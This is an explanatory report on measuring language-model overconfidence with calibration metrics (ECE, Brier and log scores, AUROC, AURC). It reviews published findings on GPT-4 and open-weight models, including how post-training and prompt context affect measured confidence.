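# Measuring overconfidence in language models with calibration metrics

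## What overconfidence is and how it is scored

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, by computing a probability for every token that could come next. When it answers a question, its output may also indicate how likely the answer is to be right. The model is overconfident when its indicated confidence is higher than its accuracy, for example when it gives answers at 90% confidence and 70% of them are right. Calibration metrics measure the mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

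Accuracy alone does not reveal overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them has low confidence in the answers it gets wrong. With that model, a user knows which answers to check.

### Confidence and the right-or-wrong mark

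Every metric described here needs only two values for each answer. The confidence is a number between 0 and 1, taken as the model's probability that its answer is correct. The correctness label is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The formulas below write these as c and z, following Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, and use N for the number of answers.

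Calibration metrics need a confidence and a correctness label for each answer. Researchers can compute the confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer (token-probability confidence), or they can ask the model to state a figure such as "80%" (verbalized confidence). The two can differ. The label comes from a correctness rule, which may be an exact match with a reference answer, a set of tests that code must pass, or the verdict of a second model acting as judge. The metrics take both inputs as given, so if the rule marks a good answer wrong, the model will look more overconfident than it is, and the error won't be visible in the score.

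Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Formally, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p.

Calibration and overconfidence are properties of a set of answers, not of any single answer, though people often use "overconfidence" more loosely. *When Confidence Fails* (2026), a study of language models in medicine, describes overconfidence both as a tendency to give high confidence to wrong answers and as confidence that exceeds accuracy. These descriptions are not equivalent. Even a perfectly calibrated model is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence. It would be overconfident only if it were wrong more often than that. In this report, overconfidence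 means the amount by which mean confidence exceeds accuracy, over a whole test or part of it.

### A hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 90% confidence on 60 of them and gets 42 right. It gives 60% confidence on the other 40 and gets 22 right.

Real models use more than two confidence values, but often not many more. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small open Qwen2.5 models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. Of the 15,000 replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Wang and colleagues sampled answers to mathematics questions from three other models and found that fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5.

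The model in the example answers 64 of the 100 questions correctly, so its accuracy is 64%. Its mean confidence is (60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.6) / 100 = 78%. Its overconfidence is the difference, 14 percentage points. Counting errors gives the same figure. A calibrated model would have made 6 errors among the 60 answers at 90% confidence and 16 among the 40 answers at 60%, for a total of 22. This model made 18 errors in each group, for a total of 36, which is 14 more than the calibrated model.

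A reliability diagram shows at which confidence levels a model is overconfident. The horizontal axis is confidence, the vertical axis is accuracy, and the diagonal from bottom left to top right marks perfect calibration. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The example has one point at 60% confidence and 55% accuracy, just below the diagonal, and another at 90% confidence and 70% accuracy, far below it. The model is therefore overconfident at both points, and much more so at 90% confidence.

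Guo and colleagues note that such a plot does not show how many answers each point represents, and here the worse point represents more of the answers. Small groups are also noisy, with a standard error of about 6 points for the group of 60 and about 8 for the group of 40. The 20-point gap at the top is well outside the noise, but the 5-point gap lower down could easily be chance.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its number of answers, n:

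ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy in bin − mean confidence in bin|

If each confidence level is its own bin, the expected calibration error is 0.6 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14.

The ECE matches the 14 points of overconfidence because both bins err in the same direction. If the model had instead got 34 of the 40 questions right at 60%, its accuracy would have been 76% against the same mean confidence of 78%, an overconfidence of only 2 points. Its confidence would have been 20 points too high in one bin and 25 points too low in the other. These gaps nearly cancel in the difference of means but add up in the ECE, which would have been 0.22. Because ECE measures miscalibration in both directions, a high value does not necessarily mean that a model is overconfident. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that the difference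 of means can also be zero while confidence and accuracy differ widely in parts of the diagram.

Some variants weigh the gaps differently. RMS calibration error squares each gap before averaging, then takes the square root, which gives √(0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.0025) ≈ 0.158 for the example. Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, here 0.20. All of these metrics depend on how the bins are drawn, though the example doesn't show this because it has only two confidence levels.

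### Scoring each answer

The Brier score does without bins. It takes the squared difference between confidence and outcome for every answer and averages:

Brier score = (1 / N) Σ (c − z)²

A right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81; at 60%, they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total for the example is 42 × 0.01 + 18 × 0.81 + 22 × 0.16 + 18 × 0.36 = 25, and dividing by the 100 answers gives a score of 0.25. More than half of the total (14.58) comes from the 18 wrong answers at 90%. A model that assigned 50% confidence to every answer would also score exactly 0.25, whatever its accuracy, so by this measure the example model's overstatement cancels the benefit of the information in its confidence.

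The log score replaces the square with a logarithm:

Log score = −(1 / N) Σ [z ln c + (1 − z) ln(1 − c)]

Log loss is the mean of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. At 90% confidence, a right answer has a loss of 0.105 and a wrong one 2.303. At 60%, the losses are 0.511 and 0.916. The average over the hundred answers is about 0.736, which is worse than the 0.693 of the model that always gives 50%.

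Lower is better on both scores, and both are proper scoring rules, so stating the true probability gives the best expected result. The log score penalizes confident errors much more heavily. If the model had said 99% instead of 90% on the same 60 questions, its Brier score would have risen from 0.25 to about 0.28 and its log score from 0.736 to about 1.11. If it had said 100%, its Brier score would have been 0.28 and its log score infinite. Lane considers it a drawback that a single answer can weigh so much, particularly when some of the reference answers are wrong. Language models may well state a confidence of 100%, so anyone using the log score first has to decide how to handle certainty, for instance by capping it at 99%, and the cap then affects the result.

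### Do right answers get the higher numbers?

Everything so far concerns the numbers themselves or mixes them with something else. A separate question is whether the model's confidence puts its right answers above its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, but it has a simpler meaning. Take one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUROC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with ties counting half:

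AUROC = P(c of right answer > c of wrong answer) + ½ P(the two are equal)

In the example there are 64 × 36 = 2,304 such pairs. In 42 × 18 = 756 of them, the right answer has a confidence of 90% and the wrong one 60%. In another 1,152, both answers have the same confidence, and each of these ties counts as half. AUROC is therefore (756 + 576) / 2,304 ≈ 0.578, not much above the 0.5 expected by chance.

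Ranking matters most when the model may decline to answer or when someone else can handle the doubtful cases. In selective prediction, the system answers only if its confidence reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. If the example model answers everything, coverage is 100% and risk is 36%. If it answers only at 90% confidence, coverage falls to 60% and risk falls modestly, to 18 / 60 = 30%.

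Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that with perfectly calibrated confidence, a threshold of 0.8 keeps the error rate among accepted answers below 20%. By the same reasoning, someone who set the threshold at 0.9 here would expect an error rate of at most 10% but get 30%.

Moving the threshold step by step traces a curve of risk against coverage, and the area under it, AURC, sums up the whole range. To compute it, Luo and colleagues sort the answers from most to least confident, take the error rate among the first k answers for every k from 1 to N, and average those N error rates:

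AURC = (1 / N) Σ (errors among the k most confident answers / k)

The formula assumes no ties, but the example has many. Averaging over all ways of breaking them gives an AURC of about 0.314. At the same accuracy, AURC would be 0.36 if confidence were unrelated to correctness and about 0.076 if it sorted the answers perfectly, so the range of possible AURC values depends on accuracy. Two models with different accuracy can therefore differ in AURC even if their confidence is equally informative.

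### Good on one count, poor on the other

Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking answers, or the reverse. In the table, the hundred answers and their marks stay the same, and only the confidence attached to them changes.

| Confidence attached to the same 100 answers | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 60 answers, 60% on 40 (the example) | 78% | 0.14 | 0.250 | 0.736 | 0.578 | 0.314 |
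| The same two groups at 70% and 55% | 64% | 0 | 0.225 | 0.642 | 0.578 | 0.314 |
| 64% on every answer | 64% | 0 | 0.230 | 0.653 | 0.500 | 0.360 |
| 95% on right answers, 85% on wrong ones | 91.4% | 0.338 | 0.262 | 0.716 | 1.000 | 0.076 |

Replacing the two stated confidence levels with the accuracy observed at each removes the calibration error and leaves the ranking unchanged. The third row is a constant forecast, which has a perfect ECE and beats the original model on both the Brier and log scores. But it doesn't distinguish answers to trust from answers to doubt, which is why Wang and colleagues report AUROC alongside ECE. The model in the last row is extremely overconfident about its mistakes, yet a threshold at 90% would perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good selective prediction.

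Data from Ghosh and colleagues show a pattern close to the third row. They compared two kinds of confidence on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. One was stated confidence, elicited as one of five verbal labels and converted to recalibrated probabilities. The other was agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. Stated confidence had the better ECE (0.037 against 0.070, with 15 bins), largely because it stayed near the overall accuracy and never rose above 50% in nine of the ten combinations of model and test. Agreement had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171) because it separated right from wrong answers much more sharply, so choosing by ECE alone would have meant picking the less useful signal. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so the figures may not carry over to larger ones, but the arithmetic behind the reversal does not depend on size.

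Confidence scores can also be useful for ranking when they are poorly calibrated. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of asking for confidence in models that carry out tasks in several steps. All three produced points well below the diagonal. The scores were still useful for ranking, but they needed recalibration before they could serve as probabilities.

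### Where the metrics come from

The oldest of these measures comes from meteorology. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed his score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), out of concern that existing schemes tempted forecasters into "playing the system". His version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the score used today for right-or-wrong outcomes. Mahdi Pakdaman Naeini and two colleagues set out binned calibration error, with ten bins, in *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) and again in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015), the paper that Guo and colleagues cite for it. Their measure compared the predicted probability of an event with how often the event occurred. Guo and colleagues applied it to a network's confidence in its own chosen label, and language-model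 research has adopted this form. On an image-recognition test, they found that the average confidence of LeNet, a 1998 design, closely matched its accuracy, while a 110-layer ResNet from 2016 was more accurate but substantially overconfident. Selective prediction developed separately, and *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) traces it to work by Chow in 1970.

Lane credits the study by Guo and colleagues with starting the current interest in calibration metrics, and counts 82 major metrics, with about ten new ones proposed each year since that study. Model developers have been slower to use them. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any. They name one earlier exception, OpenAI's report on GPT-4.

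## GPT-4 before and after training on human feedback

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains two reliability diagrams, one for GPT-4 after pretraining and one after post-training. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a large body of text. Post-training then makes it behave as an assistant. For GPT-4 this included reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's responses and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. On the same questions, the ECE rose about tenfold, from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after post-training.

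The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four options per question.

### Reading confidence from the answer letters

Lettered options make it easy to measure a model's confidence from its token probabilities. The prompt gives the question and the options and stops where the answer letter should come. Researchers then look up the model's probabilities for A, B, C and D as the next token, which might be 0.72, 0.15, 0.09 and 0.04. OpenAI sorted these probabilities into bins and plotted the share of options in each bin that were correct.

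Each question therefore enters the plot four times, once for each option. Exactly one option is right and the four probabilities add up to about 1, so mean confidence and mean accuracy are both about 25% for any model, and overconfidence averaged over the whole plot is always close to zero. A model that assigns too much probability to its top option will instead have points below the diagonal at high confidence and above it at low confidence.

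Counting all four options also makes the ECE smaller. Suppose a model always puts 90% on one option, splits the rest evenly among the other three, and is right 70% of the time. The ECE of its chosen answers is 0.20. When all options are counted, the chosen answers have a gap of 20 points and a quarter of the weight. The other options have a confidence of 3.3% and are right 10% of the time, so they have a gap of 6.7 points and three quarters of the weight. The ECE is then 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10, half the figure for the chosen answers. GPT-4's 0.074 is therefore not directly comparable with an ECE computed on chosen answers only.

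The plots show that GPT-4's letter probabilities matched the observed frequencies very closely before post-training and less closely afterwards. A loss of ability is unlikely to explain the change, since OpenAI found that the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of its exams. But the plots cover one model on part of one test, and they don't isolate the training step that worsened calibration. The second plot is labeled "ppo", for proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm. But developers usually train a model on example responses before they apply reinforcement learning, and the report gives no details of the training method. The plots also don't cover the confidence that a user would see in GPT-4's written answers.

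### Anthropic's earlier results and P(True)

The pretrained model's good calibration was consistent with earlier evidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four sizes of Anthropic model, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests, including TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, as long as the prompt labelled the options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. However, replacing the last option with "none of the above" reduced both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely.

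Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on models after RLHF and found that they looked badly miscalibrated. Raising the temperature, which flattens a probability distribution, fixed most of the problem. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At their setting of 2.5, an option at 97% with three rivals at 1% each drops to about 68%. The order of the options stays the same, so accuracy does too. The same temperature largely fixed calibration on three tests, which suggests that RLHF had mostly made the model's probabilities too extreme and left much of the information in them intact. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that a temperature change can't repair.

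Letter probabilities are not available for questions without options. The probability of the answer's wording is a poor substitute, because "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" split the probability even though both are right. Kadavath and colleagues proposed an alternative called P(True). The model first writes an answer. The researchers then show it the question with this proposed answer, ask whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and take the probability of (A) as the confidence. This is still a token probability, but the token is part of a judgment of the answer rather than the answer itself.

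P(True) worked on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, mathematics problems and programming, with some help from the prompt. It was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% when the prompt had no examples. Adding 20 examples made its calibration reasonable but improved AUROC much less. Showing the model five of its own attempts before asking about one of them also helped, mainly on tasks with short answers. Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right considerably more often than the model's answers overall.

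Kadavath and colleagues noticed that models were worse at judging their own answers than options written by people. They suggested that a model's own answers may lie close to the boundary of what it can tell apart, or that the model may be overconfident about them.

### Six open-weight models

OpenAI compared one pretrained model with one post-trained model, and the post-trained one may also have had a different kind of prompt. Chat models normally receive text in a chat template, which uses markers to separate the user's messages from the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated the effect of post-training from that of the template. They tested six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), each as a base model and as an instruction-tuned model (the released chat version,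 after all of its post-training) with and without the template. They measured confidence from the answer letters on MMLU and calculated ECE with ten bins of equal width.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, instruction-tuned, no template | ECE, instruction-tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
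| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Calibration worsened in all six models, as it had in GPT-4. On average, post-training raised ECE by 13.1 points and accuracy by 3.7, while the template added another 2.7 points to ECE and 1.1 to accuracy. The template is therefore at most a minor cause of the worse calibration. The effect of post-training varied widely, with ECE less than doubling for Llama 3.1 70B and increasing almost sevenfold for Gemma 3 4B.

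According to the paper, the calculation covers all four options, but some of the values look too high for that. Gemma 3 4B with the template was right on 58% of the questions. If it had given one option 100% probability every time, its ECE would have been about 0.21 over all options, which is half the reported figure, and 0.42 over its chosen answers alone, which is consistent with the table. The table probably covers only chosen answers, in which case its values can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 0.074.

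The researchers then asked for confidence explicitly in three ways: with P(True), as a percentage, and on a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high" that they converted to numbers. The instruction-tuned models with the template had a higher ECE than their base versions for every model and every method. The template itself had no consistent effect here. With P(True), it lowered the ECE of three instruction-tuned models and raised it for the other three. (How stated confidence compares with token probabilities on the same answers is the subject of the next section.)

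### More confidence in the model's own answers

The same study tested whether models are overconfident about their own answers. The researchers showed each model a question with a proposed answer, placed either in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message. They did this for all four options, so the model would not have chosen most of the answers attributed to it.

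Models were more confident when the answer appeared as their own. On MMLU, the average difference was 15.8 percentage points with P(True), 18.1 with stated percentages and 26.8 with the verbal scale. The paper's headline claim that models assign up to 26% more confidence to their own responses comes from the last figure. That figure is an average over six models, which differed widely. With stated percentages, the difference was 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 for Qwen3 30B.

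Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also added up each model's confidence in the four options, which should total 100% because only one can be right. Depending on the method, the average total ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and from 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. Attributing the answers to the user reduced the excess confidence but didn't remove it.

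ECE also improved, by 9.8 to 26.1 points on average, but this is not fully independent evidence. Three quarters of the answers in this experiment were wrong by design, so anything that lowers confidence across the board will tend to lower ECE, whether or not the model has become better at recognizing wrong answers. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording, for instance "your answer" or "the answer", so the comparison may not isolate the effect of whose message the answer is in.

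The pattern also appears outside multiple-choice questions. The researchers repeated the test on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options, and found average differences in confidence of 7.5 to 19.6 points. GPT-5.2, the only proprietary model they tested, showed differences of 7.6 to 22.2 points on MMLU. They interpret the effect as a kind of self-consistency, in which the model treats having given an answer as a reason to believe it. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite effect. As a remedy, they propose presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence, which requires no retraining but does not fix the underlying cause.

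### Cases where post-training helped

A larger evaluation had less consistent results. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 models with up to 9 billion parameters on recognizing what a user wants, such as setting an alarm. They measured calibration on 500 voice assistant requests, with 60 possible labels. In eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the instruction-tuned version had a higher ECE in five and a lower one in three. The three decreases were from 0.220 to 0.085 for Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.173 to 0.066 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 0.396 to 0.329 for Llama 3.1 8B.

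Llama 3.1 8B appears in both studies, and its calibration got worse in one and better in the other. The studies used different tasks and measured confidence differently. Ganesh and colleagues let the models write the label freely and added up the log-probabilities of its tokens, which is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities. A label of two tokens at 90% each gets a confidence of 81%, so longer labels score lower even if the model is no less sure of them. The model could also write something that is not a label. They call the measure an approximate proxy for this reason, and note that a very inaccurate model can have a low ECE if its confidence is always low. Their result is good evidence against a universal rule but weaker evidence about how often post-training improves calibration.

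Changes in accuracy further complicate such comparisons. If post-training makes an overconfident model more accurate without changing its confidence, its ECE falls. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found this effect in Qwen3-4B-Instruct after reinforcement learning. Higher accuracy narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but the underlying calibration problem remained. Supervised fine-tuning (learning from example responses) on the same data lowered the average ECE to 0.034. The training data covered the same seven benchmark tasks and included exercises in judging answers, so ordinary fine-tuning may not have this benefit.

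*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning on example responses significantly worsened calibration, and that RLHF afterwards made little further difference. If the same happened with GPT-4, its higher ECE would be due more to the example responses than to the human feedback, but we can't tell from OpenAI's two plots. For models that process images as well as text, *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found no consistent change in calibration after fine-tuning.

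These results show that post-training often makes models less calibrated, as it did GPT-4, particularly when confidence is measured from the probabilities of answer letters, but this does not always happen. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning can typically restore good calibration in models trained on human preferences. Later work has also trained models with a reward for calibration.

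### Missing figures in recent reports

Anyone who wants to know whether a current model has the same problem will usually have to measure its calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine recent releases, including Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, the three families in the table above. Outside researchers could measure calibration in these three families before and after instruction tuning because the developers had published both versions. For closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, also among the nine, outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's comparison without access to the pretrained model.

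Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe their review as an illustration, not a complete survey, and say that they may have missed isolated cases.

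## The same answers scored by token probability and by stated confidence

Published comparisons differ on whether token probability or stated confidence is better calibrated. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) reports both findings, citing a different study for each.

### Three studies, conflicting results

The results in *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) favored stated confidence. The researchers tested five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and TruthfulQA. Many chat models did not expose their token probabilities, so the researchers drew ten answers to each question and used the share matching the most common answer as an estimate of its probability. For GPT-4, this estimate had an ECE of 0.078 on trivia, 0.219 on science and 0.445 on TruthfulQA. The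 confidence GPT-4 stated with its answer had an ECE of 0.024, 0.201 and 0.350 on the same datasets. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each further reduced the ECE to 0.056 on science and 0.198 on TruthfulQA.

There were exceptions. Claude 1's stated confidence had the higher ECE on the science test and TruthfulQA. For Llama 2 70B, stated confidence had the lower ECE on all three tests but was worse for selective prediction on two of them.

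Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) reached the opposite conclusion in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* They asked four models to answer questions drawn from Google searches and write "certain" or "uncertain" after each answer. They also classified each answer as certain or uncertain by its tokens' average log-probability, using the cutoff that worked best on a fifth of the questions. On the remaining questions, the token-based classification matched whether the answer was correct in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 45% to 63% for the models' stated certainty.

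Some of this advantage comes from adjusting the cutoff, since the stated verdicts had no comparable adjustment. Llama 2 7B answered only 30% of the questions correctly, so a rule that called every answer uncertain would have agreed with the labels 70% of the time, nearly as often as the token-based verdict (73%). For ChatGPT, the token-based verdict did better than this rule, agreeing 67% of the time compared with 58%. The two kinds of confidence are also not interchangeable, because Ni and colleagues found that they were only weakly related across answers, with rank correlations between 0.13 and 0.38.

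*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) tested five models, from Vicuna 13B to GPT-4. Most stated confidences lay between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of 5, and accuracy at each level was much lower than the confidence stated. The researchers suggest that the models may be imitating the way people talk about confidence. Methods that use a model's internal probabilities were slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522 in the researchers' example.

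These studies used different models, questions, correctness rules and metrics. Even within one study, the two kinds of confidence may belong to different answers. Tian and colleagues, for example, scored the most common of ten sampled answers by one method and a separately generated guess by the other. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

### One answer, three contexts

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) removed most of these differences by holding the answer fixed. They tested five open-weight chat models from the Llama, Mistral, Ministral and Qwen families, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and four subjects from MMLU. Each of the 20 combinations of model and test, which they call settings, has 734 to 1,155 questions. The models answered in a few words of free text, without seeing any answer options.

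Using a prompt from the study by Tian and colleagues, the researchers asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. They took both the answer and the stated confidence from the same reply. Under the default correctness rule, which ignored case and punctuation, an answer counted as correct if it matched a reference answer, contained one or was contained in one. The researchers then varied only how they measured token-probability confidence, keeping each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed.

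A model's probability for a given token depends on all the text before it. Researchers can therefore place an existing answer after any text they like and look up the probability of each of its tokens in turn. Kim and Kang combined the probabilities of an answer's n tokens by taking their geometric mean, known as the length-normalized likelihood:

Length-normalized likelihood = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

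Taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities removes the penalty on longer answers that affected the study by Ganesh and colleagues. An answer of ten tokens at 90% each scores 0.90 instead of 0.35. But the geometric mean is not the probability of the answer. Suppose a name has four tokens, and the model gives 20% to the first and 95% to each of the others, because the rest of the name is obvious once it has begun. The probability of the whole name is 0.17, but its length-normalized likelihood is 0.64, because the three easy tokens offset most of the model's doubt about the first.

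The researchers measured this value in three contexts:

- In the bare context, the user's message contains the question followed by "Answer:", and the answer begins the assistant's message.
- In the Answer slot, the user's message contains only the question, and the assistant's message begins with "Answer:".
- In the Guess slot, the user's message contains the full request for a guess and a probability, and the assistant's message begins with "Guess:". The model originally produced the answer here.

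The table gives averages over the 20 settings.

| Confidence | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, bare context | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 | 0.496 |
| Token probability, Answer slot | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 | 0.511 |
| Token probability, Guess slot | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 | 0.392 |
| Stated by the model | 0.913 on right answers, 0.813 on wrong ones | 0.433 | 0.702 | 0.444 |

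Mean token-probability confidence rises from 0.149 in the bare context to 0.732 in the Guess slot, although the answers are identical. AUROC rises from 0.568 to 0.757, above the 0.702 for stated confidence, and it improves in all 20 settings. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so the change of context must have reordered the answers rather than just raising every confidence by the same amount.

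The average ECE barely changes because large changes in opposite directions cancel. In each setting, Kim and Kang took the difference between the ECE of stated confidence and that of token-probability confidence. In the bare context, this gap averages 0.304 in absolute value. Moving to the Guess slot changes it by 0.287 on average, almost as much as the gap itself. For AUROC, the average gap is 0.145 and the average change is 0.189. In 8 of the 20 settings, the kind of confidence with the better ECE in the bare context has the worse ECE in the Guess slot, and the 95% intervals rule out a tie in both contexts. The kind with the better AUROC also switches in 8 settings, and it switches in 5 more where the switch could be noise.

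### Why the ECE verdict depends on accuracy

Mean token-probability confidence is too low in the bare context, where it is below accuracy in 18 of 20 settings, and too high in the Guess slot, where it is above accuracy in all 20. Which error is smaller depends on how often the model is right.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every answer had a confidence of 0.15 in the bare context and 0.73 in the Guess slot. ECE would then be the absolute difference between that confidence and the model's accuracy. For a model that is right 70% of the time, ECE would be 0.55 in the bare context and 0.03 in the Guess slot. For a model that is right 30% of the time, it would be 0.15 and 0.43. The two contexts would have the same ECE at an accuracy of 44%.

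In the Guess slot, token-probability confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than stated confidence in eight of the ten settings with accuracy above 50%, and in none of the settings with accuracy below 50%. A researcher could therefore reverse a conclusion about calibration by choosing easier questions, even if the confidences stayed the same.

### The instruction matters most

The Guess slot differs from the bare context in several ways, so Kim and Kang changed the prompt one part at a time. Moving the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the assistant's had little effect. Adding an instruction to give only a best guess, as short as possible, had a large effect. With "Answer:" in the assistant's message, it raised the AUROC of token-probability confidence from 0.549 to 0.722 and the mean confidence from 0.185 to 0.562. Asking for a probability hardly improved the AUROC.

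A likely explanation, which the experiment doesn't test directly, is that a chat model given a bare question tends to reply in a full sentence. A one-word answer, right or wrong, gets a low probability because it is an unusual way to begin. The instruction makes short answers normal, so the probabilities can reflect differences in content. This would be a version of the problem Kadavath and colleagues described, in which an answer's probability depends partly on its wording.

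The headline figures also depend on a rather weak starting point. When the starting point is a prompt that already asks for a short guess, moving to the Guess slot changes the ECE gap by 0.113 instead of 0.287, and the AUROC gap by 0.050 instead of 0.189. The intervals then don't support a flip in the better kind of confidence in any setting. Still, a paper needs to say more than that its prompt did not ask for confidence. The Answer slot and the short-guess prompt both fit that description, and the better kind of confidence differs between them in 4 settings under ECE and 3 under AUROC.

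Selection also explains part of the high confidence in the Guess slot. The models chose the most probable token at each step, so an answer tends to have a high probability in the context that produced it. To measure this effect, the researchers also had each model answer the same questions under the short-guess prompt. The two sets of answers had almost the same mean confidence in the bare context, but in the Guess slot, the answers produced there averaged 0.187 higher. The short-guess answers had their highest AUROC in the short-guess prompt (0.775, against 0.730 in the Guess slot).

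This supports the paper's advice that if a system uses token probabilities to decide whether to give its own answer, developers should read those probabilities, and set any threshold, in the prompt that generated the answer. When Kim and Kang fitted a correction to the confidences from one context and applied it to those from another, the Brier score was worse in all 20 settings than with a correction fitted to the second context.

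The shift was much smaller when the models saw lettered options and replied with a letter. The ECE gap changed by 0.057 or less in four of the five models, but by up to 0.343 in Qwen3.5-9B. So measurements from answer letters, such as OpenAI's for GPT-4, may be less affected by this problem than measurements on free text.

### Context against the other choices

Three other choices also affect the comparison. Researchers could count an answer as correct only if it exactly matches a reference answer, use the probability of the first token alone as the confidence (a change in token aggregation), or calculate ECE by a method other than the usual ten-bin calculation. The table shows the average absolute change each choice made to the gap between stated and token-probability confidence.

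| Choice | ECE gap, bare context | ECE gap, Guess slot | AUROC gap, bare context | AUROC gap, Guess slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness rule | 0.181 | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| Token aggregation | 0.054 | 0.060 | 0.070 | 0.026 |
| ECE estimator | 0.005–0.027 | 0.004–0.010 | not applicable | not applicable |

The change of context has the largest effect, at 0.287 for ECE and 0.189 for AUROC. The estimator matters least, since the number of flips under ECE stayed at 8 with anywhere from 5 to 50 bins.

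The correctness rule strongly affects the gap between the two methods' ECEs in the bare context but hardly affects it in the Guess slot, because ECE depends on accuracy as well as confidence. Exact matching lowered mean accuracy from 49.3% to 38.7% (excluding TruthfulQA, where hardly any answer matches exactly). Stated confidence was already above accuracy, so its error grew. In the bare context, token-probability confidence was mostly below accuracy, so its error shrank. Together, these changes would shift the gap by about twice the 10.6-point drop in accuracy, or 0.21, which is close to the observed 0.181. In the Guess slot, both kinds of confidence were too high, so both errors grew by about the same amount and the gap barely changed.

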